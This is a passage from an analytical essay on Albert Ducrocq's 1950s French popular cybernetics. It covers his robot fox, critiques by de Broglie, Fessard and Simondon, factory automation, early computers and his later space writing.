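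"Organisation against entropy" is too broad a definition of life. A refrigerator uses feedback to keep its inside cold in a warm kitchen, but it is not alive. The word "natural" in Ducrocq's phrase would exclude the refrigerator, but only because it is man-made. De Broglie gives a better way to tell living things from machines: living things can assimilate matter from outside, repair themselves and reproduce. Ducrocq may have added conditions like these, but Johnson mentions none.

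Ducrocq soon devoted a book to the subject, *Logique de la vie* (1956) ("The Logic of Life"). Julliard published the 236-page book, which a French defence library catalogues under cybernetics and the philosophy of biology. He was still writing about the subject in *Le Roman de la vie* (1970) ("The Story of Life"), a paperback about the origin of life and the second volume of a set called "Cybernetics and the Universe".

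### What a working model can show

Two French scientists, de Broglie and Alfred Fessard (1900–1982), had already set limits on comparisons like these. Fessard did more than anyone to rebuild French research on the nervous system after the war. Their criticisms date from 1951 to 1953, before Ducrocq's book appeared, and there is no sign that either man had his robots in mind.

De Broglie first objected that cybernetics was a branch of classical physics. Living things stay stable for years, and species for thousands of years. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had argued that this was possible only because atoms and molecules, including those that carry heredity, cannot change gradually but only in sudden quantum jumps. A theory without quantum physics could therefore not explain life. This is a good objection to cybernetics as a complete theory of life, but it weakens the comparison between a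 body and a ship much less. A theory of how parts work together need not explain what holds the parts together, just as engineers can explain a governor without explaining why iron is solid.

De Broglie's other objection was about thought. He argued that calculating machines do only the work people built them to do, have no desire to go beyond what is already known, and are not conscious of their own existence. He doubted that a machine could ever make a great scientific discovery. His first point proves less than he wanted, because Ducrocq built the rule by which Miso chose its turns but did not plan its route across a room. Even a very simple machine can therefore do things that its maker did not specify. A feedback loop is not evidence for or against consciousness. De Broglie concluded that cybernetics alone would not solve the "triple enigma" of life, consciousness and thought.

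Fessard's objections dealt more closely with the details of a machine like the fox. Barbara's *Alfred Fessard* recounts that Fessard took cybernetics seriously and invited Wiener and McCulloch to Paris. At the CNRS conference of 1951, he welcomed the use of machines to understand the nervous system, provided that experiments followed, but he warned that different mechanisms can produce the same result.

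Ducrocq's own figures illustrate the problem. A second robot with no disc, which simply alternated between right and left turns, would behave exactly like Miso at the first two obstacles. At the third, after turning 50 degrees right and 30 left, Miso turns left again, while the other robot would turn right. Someone who had watched only the first two turns could wrongly conclude that the alternating robot remembers angles. A machine that behaves like an animal is weak evidence about the animal's nerves until someone finds and tests a case where rival mechanisms would behave differently.

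In a lecture at the Sorbonne in 1953, Fessard added that the nerve circuits cyberneticians proposed were too fragile, because removing a single neuron from most of them would spoil the properties of the whole circuit. He also thought cyberneticians had overlooked plasticity, each neuron's capacity to change how readily it responds. Barbara connects this with Fessard's wider complaint that rigid wiring diagrams left out chance and interactions between neurons that do not depend on fixed connections.

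At the 1951 conference, Grey Walter had given the best reply from Ducrocq's side of the argument. He told Fessard that it had so far always been possible to build an electronic equivalent of any property of the nervous system, simple or complex, and that no known physiological phenomenon ruled out the comparison. This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks a machine could never do what nerves do, but it does not answer Fessard's warning, because an electronic equivalent may produce the same result in a different way.

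Ducrocq's fox partly answers the objection about plasticity, since its *caractériel* changes the sensitivity of a circuit with experience. But it supports Fessard on fragility, because one relay carries out all of the fox's "judgement". If that relay fails, the fox can no longer use what it sees and hears to choose between walking and exploring.

Some of the dispute was about words. Latil shared Ducrocq's enthusiasm but thought it was anthropomorphism to credit machines with memory or judgement. Johnson notes that he would not even speak of their "errors", only of deviations. Ducrocq often put such words in quotation marks, as when the fox "decided" to walk, but he wrote of its judgement and memory without them. Fessard was more generous than Latil in one respect. In 1951 he defined thought by the operations it can perform, and he accepted that machines think by that definition, though without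 the mental experience of a human brain.

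## Computers, automatic factories and thinking machines, from 1955 to today

Ducrocq told the history of technology as a series of jobs that people handed over to their devices. His chapter "Destinée des machines" ("The Destiny of Machines") starts with the human body, which can do every job but has little strength, and ends with factories that correct themselves. Wiener had already sketched a history of machines from clockwork through steam to electronics, but Ducrocq, as Johnson observes, went back to the Stone Age.

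### From the flint to the machine tool

Early humans picked up sharp flints they found. Later they copied and improved them, which led to many kinds of tool. Ducrocq defines a tool on page 28 as something that lets its user apply energy selectively to whatever he is governing, with the energy coming directly from the body. He describes a machine on page 30 as something that transforms energy to perform a particular action.

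Ducrocq calls the passage from tool to machine "imperceptible", and borderline cases are easy to find. A knife directs the push of a hand along an edge. A geared hand drill converts slow cranking into fast rotation, so it fits his definition of a machine, although a person's arm still powers it.

Until the end of the eighteenth century, people or natural forces drove every machine. Steam engines and later electric motors removed this limit, and machine tools multiplied. Engineers also linked a machine's movements together, so that a few commands could set off a whole planned sequence. But factories still needed workers because of the slack in long chains of gears and levers.

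These workers are central to Ducrocq's forecast. On page 40, he writes that the worker watched the job by eye and then ordered the movements needed to correct any deviation. In the ship scheme, the pilot notices deviations, but on page 77 Ducrocq calls the same worker a helmsman. The worker probably filled both posts, since he read the gauge and moved the lever. Ducrocq's prediction that people will stop being helmsmen therefore implies that they will also give up part of the pilot's work.

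### The factory under servo-control

Ducrocq judged on page 77 that it demeaned a person to serve as a mere link in a servo-control loop. Factories had seemed to need such people only because nobody could see another way to do the work. Motors had already freed people from supplying the power, and he expected people to be freed from steering as well in the second half of the twentieth century. He called this "la vraie libération", the true liberation. The new age would belong to the "usine asservie" (page 76), the factory under servo-control. Latil wrote a similar chapter on the way to "factories without men".

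Suppose a factory's cutting tool wears down so that each metal rod comes out 0.01 millimetres thicker than the last. If a worker measures every twentieth rod and then resets the tool, the error grows to 0.2 millimetres between resets. An automatic gauge that measures every rod and adjusts the tool after each one keeps the error at about 0.01 millimetres. The factory no longer needs a worker to measure the rods or reset the tool, but somebody still has to decide how thick the rods should be.

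Ducrocq credited electronics with making this possible. An electric signal can carry an order without gears or levers, so a long chain of command no longer requires many loose parts. Electronic circuits can also process the information they carry, which allowed machines to fill the higher posts.

### Does the machine become captain?

In his most ambitious sentence about machines, on page 41, Ducrocq writes that the machine has already entered the circuit at the level of servo-control and now means to move up it and "prendre possession de tous les postes du schéma cybernétique" (take over every post in the cybernetic scheme).

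Taken literally, "every post" includes the captain, because Ducrocq's diagram starts with him. Johnson comes close to this reading when he writes that the computer "might be seen" as the last stage of substitution, in which a machine could reproduce even the captain's station. But this is Johnson's interpretation of the ship analogy, which Guilbaud also used, and Johnson cites no page on which Ducrocq has a machine choose the ship's destination. On page 77, Ducrocq promises much less, since the machine replaces only the helmsman.

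The two pages are compatible if one machine can act as captain to another. Take a heating system in which an outdoor sensor sets the target temperature for the water in the radiators. The target is 60 degrees when it is freezing outside, and 2 degrees less for every degree above freezing, so at 10 degrees outside it is 40. A second device heats the water to that target, which makes the first device its captain. But an engineer chose the rule because the people in the house wanted to be warm. Guilbaud similarly wrote that many devices develop a hierarchy of settings, each subordinate to another. Machines could fill every post in every such loop while people still chose the purpose of the whole system.

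Latil had no doubt that people would keep this role. He dismissed the fear that thinking machines would subjugate people because, at each stage of automation, humans delegate the programme and set the limits within which the machine works (page 314). This is a good answer to anyone who imagines that machines will acquire purposes from nowhere. It is a weaker answer to Dubarle's fear of 1948, because people could give a governing machine its goal and still be unable to foresee or resist the policies it selected. Johnson quotes nothing from Ducrocq on that danger, although the phrase "every post" raises the question more than anything he quotes from Latil.

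### Why a computer was not yet cybernetic

French writers of the early 1950s called computers *calculatrices* or *machines à calculer*. IBM France introduced the modern word, *ordinateur*, in 1955, the year of Ducrocq's book. His chapter on computers is titled "La Calculatrice instruit l'homme" ("The Calculator Instructs Man"), and a twenty-page appendix lists the world's machines.

Ducrocq held that the basic principles of mechanical calculation had not changed since Pascal's machine of 1642, only the speed. Electric motors replaced the hand that turned the gears, and then electrical pulses replaced the gears. Latil considered this the decisive advance of the age, because an electron has almost no inertia on a human scale, whereas a metal wheel takes time to start and stop.

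Speed did not make a computer cybernetic. Latil ranked calculating machines fairly low on his scale of automatism, which runs from the simple hand tool at zero to systems that adapt to their surroundings. A computer works automatically, but it follows a rigid programme that people have determined completely in advance. Johnson refers to pages 110–11 of Ducrocq's book for the same point, which follows from Ducrocq's strict definition of servo-control. A computer that calculates the path of a shell, for example, receives no information about where the shell lands, so if the wind changes it will keep giving the same wrong answer, however fast it calculates.

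The line is harder to draw than this suggests, because a fixed programme can contain a loop of its own. To find the square root of 2, a computer can start with a guess, divide 2 by the guess, and take the average of the two numbers as its next guess:

| Guess | Its square | Deviation from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.41667 | 2.00694 | 0.00694 |
| 1.414216 | 2.000006 | 0.000006 |

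The result of each step of the calculation is fed back to correct the next, although nobody has altered the programme. Ducrocq could reply that this loop stays inside the calculation, so nothing outside can disturb or correct it. If that is his reason, though, whether a computer is cybernetic depends on what engineers connect it to. The machine that calculates shell paths becomes part of a real servo-control system when a radar measures each miss and a motor re-aims the gun.

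Guilbaud was also trying to dampen enthusiasm for thinking machines. He complained that people lumped cybernetics together with robots, "intelligent" machines and anything electronic, and he mocked accounts that confused *servo-mécanismes* with *"cerveaux" mécaniques*, mechanical "brains". Ducrocq was less careful with such words. He had put "electronic brains" in the title of his 1952 book and used the phrase without apology in his account of the fox, so he could deny that an ordinary computer was cybernetic and still call it a brain.

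### A doubling every two years

Ducrocq collected figures on computers and found that their production in the Western bloc was growing geometrically, with most of the machines in the United States and England. From this he predicted on page 133 that the number in use worldwide would double every two years. If N₀ is the number at the start, the number after t years is

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/2).

Doubling every two years means growth of about 41 per cent a year. The number of machines would be 32 times as large after ten years and 1,024 times as large after twenty. In each two-year period, manufacturers would have to add as many machines as were in use at the start.

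To check the first decade, a historian would need counts for 1955 and 1965 that used the same definition of a computer. This is difficult because *machine à calculer* could mean anything from Pascal's mechanical calculator to a room-sized electronic machine. Over a longer period, arithmetic shows that the rate could not last. The years from 1955 to 2025 allow 35 doublings, which multiply the starting number by about 34 billion. If the world had begun with only 100 computers, it would now have 3.4 trillion, or about 400 for every person alive. Ducrocq had identified a trend, but Johnson reports neither a cause that would sustain it nor a date when it should end.

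Ducrocq simply acknowledged France's lag, whereas Latil treated it as a virtue. Latil criticised American "gigantism" and contrasted it with the finer spirit of European science, citing Couffignal's research at the Institut Blaise Pascal in Paris. The example was an unlucky one, because Couffignal preferred more powerful calculating units to machines that stored their programmes in memory. Johnson, following historians of computing, writes that this preference set France back significantly during the 1950s. Readers could learn more about France's position from Ducrocq's statistics than from Latil's praise of European subtlety.

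### Wiener's worries

Wiener was much less cheerful about what he had helped to start. He had worked on automatic anti-aircraft weapons during the war, but after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 he refused to take part in any research with military potential. He was also deeply concerned about what unrestrained industrial automation would do in the United States. Johnson thinks these worries partly explain the popular appeal of Wiener's books.

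Johnson finds little trace of them in the French ones. The authors discuss automatic pilots and factories without workers alongside guided missiles, pilotless rockets, the analogue computers that simulate their flight and the digital ones that calculate their paths. They present these weapons as facts about modern technology. Ducrocq's use of a hydrogen bomb to illustrate amplification fits this description. Latil was pessimistic once, on page 261, where he wrote that the machines in which cybernetics could develop all its resources seemed usable only for works of death.

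Judging by the passages that Johnson quotes, Ducrocq's book was much more a forecast than a warning. His anger at the worker's place in the loop shows that he had moral views about machines, but he saw the harm in the old factory and the remedy in the new one. Automation can end a degrading job without improving the life of the person who had it, so his argument depends on displaced workers finding something better to do and having the means to live while they do it. None of the quoted passages explains how that would happen.

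### A people of slaves

Ducrocq ends his account of the electronic fox by predicting that components would shrink, first to electronic tubes the size of a pea and then to transistors no bigger than a phonograph needle, until engineers could build an electronic brain as small as a human one. People would rely on calculating machines for more and more of their intellectual work. Great numbers of mobile robots would also populate the earth as "un peuple d'esclaves" (a people of slaves), of the most varied "races" and able to do any material task their owners gave them.

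"Slave" was partly an engineering term, as in *asservissement* and Latil's "master" and "slave" mechanisms. An engineer who calls one motor the slave of another means only that it follows the other's signal. But a "people" of slaves suggests beings who have a common life and therefore something to lose by being enslaved.

Three years after Ducrocq's book appeared, the philosopher Gilbert Simondon attacked this kind of image in a passage reprinted as *Épigraphe* (Simondon, 1958). He was writing about the culture of the time, and nothing in the passage suggests that he had Ducrocq in mind. He argued that the robot does not exist and is no more a machine than a statue is a living being. People talk of machines that threaten humanity, though they would never say that a painted figure has a good or bad will. He thought the culture held two contradictory views of technical objects, as lumps of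 useful matter without meaning and as robots that might rise up at any time. People who hold both views then talk of putting machines at the service of man, believing that enslaving them is a sure way to prevent revolt.

Simondon had been working towards this argument for some years. Alombert's selection of extracts, *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon*, includes a 1953 text that distinguishes robots from automata. A robot is meant to imitate a human being and needs a spectator for the illusion to work. The purpose of an automaton is to do a job without a person directing it, and it may do the job in a completely different way from a person. His example was the calculating machine at Couffignal's institute, which used binary numbers. People find binary very awkward, but a large machine would need many more parts to use decimal numbers.

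Simondon's distinction helps to separate what Ducrocq built from the show he made of it. The muzzle and turning head of Ducrocq's fox make it look like an animal to an audience, but the relay that switches it between walking and exploring would work just as well in a plain box. The distinction does not refute Ducrocq's claim that such machines were useful analogies for the nervous system, since an analogy can be useful without deceiving anyone.

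In another extract, Simondon describes a technical object as more than a tool and less than a slave. He argues that even the best calculating machine has less reality than an ignorant slave, because the slave can revolt. A machine can break down and behave wildly, but revolt requires a change of purpose. He describes feedback much as Ducrocq did, but argues that it only helps a machine reach an end that somebody fixed in advance, while a person can adopt new ends. Even a machine that adjusts its own goal-seeking mechanisms only follows its fixed purpose more closely.

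By this reasoning, a machine could never truly be captain, whatever post it occupied. The fox supports Simondon's conclusion, because experience changed its sensitivity without giving it any new aim. But the conclusion is hard to test. If an engineer built a machine that replaced its goals in the light of experience, Simondon could say that the rule for replacing them was its real, fixed goal. A sceptic could say the same of a person whose character and upbringing led him to change his mind. Simondon needs a further reason to treat the two cases differently, and his is that people remake their own structure when they meet information that does not fit it, while a machine's structure determines in advance what kind of information it can take in.

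### Ducrocq after cybernetics

According to Johnson, *Découverte de la cybernétique* was translated into German. Latil's and Guilbaud's books came out in English, in 1957 and 1959 respectively, so readers in Britain and America could learn about French cybernetics from two authors who were more sceptical about thinking machines than Ducrocq.

Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, describes how the Situationists, a group of radical artists and writers, attacked cybernetics in France as a tool of state and managerial power. In 1967 Raoul Vaneigem denounced the "canaille cybernéticienne", the cybernetic rabble. The same year, the philosopher Henri Lefebvre invented the "cybernanthrope", a human being who admires machines, worships equilibrium and manages his own life by technical rules. Lefebvre's complaint was very different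 from the old fear that machines would seize control, because he was criticizing people who chose to live like self-regulating systems such as Wiener's thermostat.

Vaneigem named several of the modernisers he despised, including Louis Armand, a former head of the French railways. Armand hoped that computers would relieve the anxious brains of railway staff, who would then step in only when something unexpected happened. His forecast resembles Ducrocq's, but he usefully specified what people would still do. Moatti also finds that Marxists produced little criticism of cybernetics in this period, probably because they still saw machines as liberating the worker. Ducrocq had expressed a similar view of machines on page 77.

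By then Ducrocq had turned mainly to space. *Plate-forme pour le cosmos* ("Platform for the Cosmos", 1962) came out a year after Yuri Gagarin's flight. He still used the word cybernetics, but for something much larger than machines. *Cybernétique et univers* ("Cybernetics and the Universe", 1963) is subtitled "The Story of Matter", and a second volume, *Cybernétique et Univers. Tome II* (1966), tells the story of life. A French defence library files its copy of the 1963 book under cybernetics but puts the paperback reissue, *Le Roman de la matière* (1970), under astronomy and cosmology.

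Ducrocq's interest in space also predated these books. He told a friend, whose memoir the Société astronomique de France published, that his passion for it began before the war at an exhibition in the Palais de la Découverte, the Paris science museum. He founded the weekly *Air et Cosmos* with Jacques Morisset, and on 21 July 1969 he shouted to listeners of the radio station Europe 1 that man had walked on the Moon. When he died in 2001, CNES, the French space agency, published a tribute that remembered him as the only French person to interview Gagarin and did not mention cybernetics.

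Historians have since returned to Ducrocq's earlier career. Le Roux wrote an 803-page history of French cybernetics. Johnson argues that scholars have concentrated on information theory, which influenced Lévi-Strauss, Lacan and the structuralist movement, and have neglected the practical side of cybernetics: command, servo-control and machines. Ducrocq's book belongs mainly to that practical side. Johnson believes that books like it prepared the ground for later French debates about technology, and he names Simondon among the thinkers for whom cybernetics mattered. His article documents the contents of the three books very well, but it cites no reviews or sales figures for Ducrocq's and no later thinker who drew on it, so the book's own influence is a reasonable guess.
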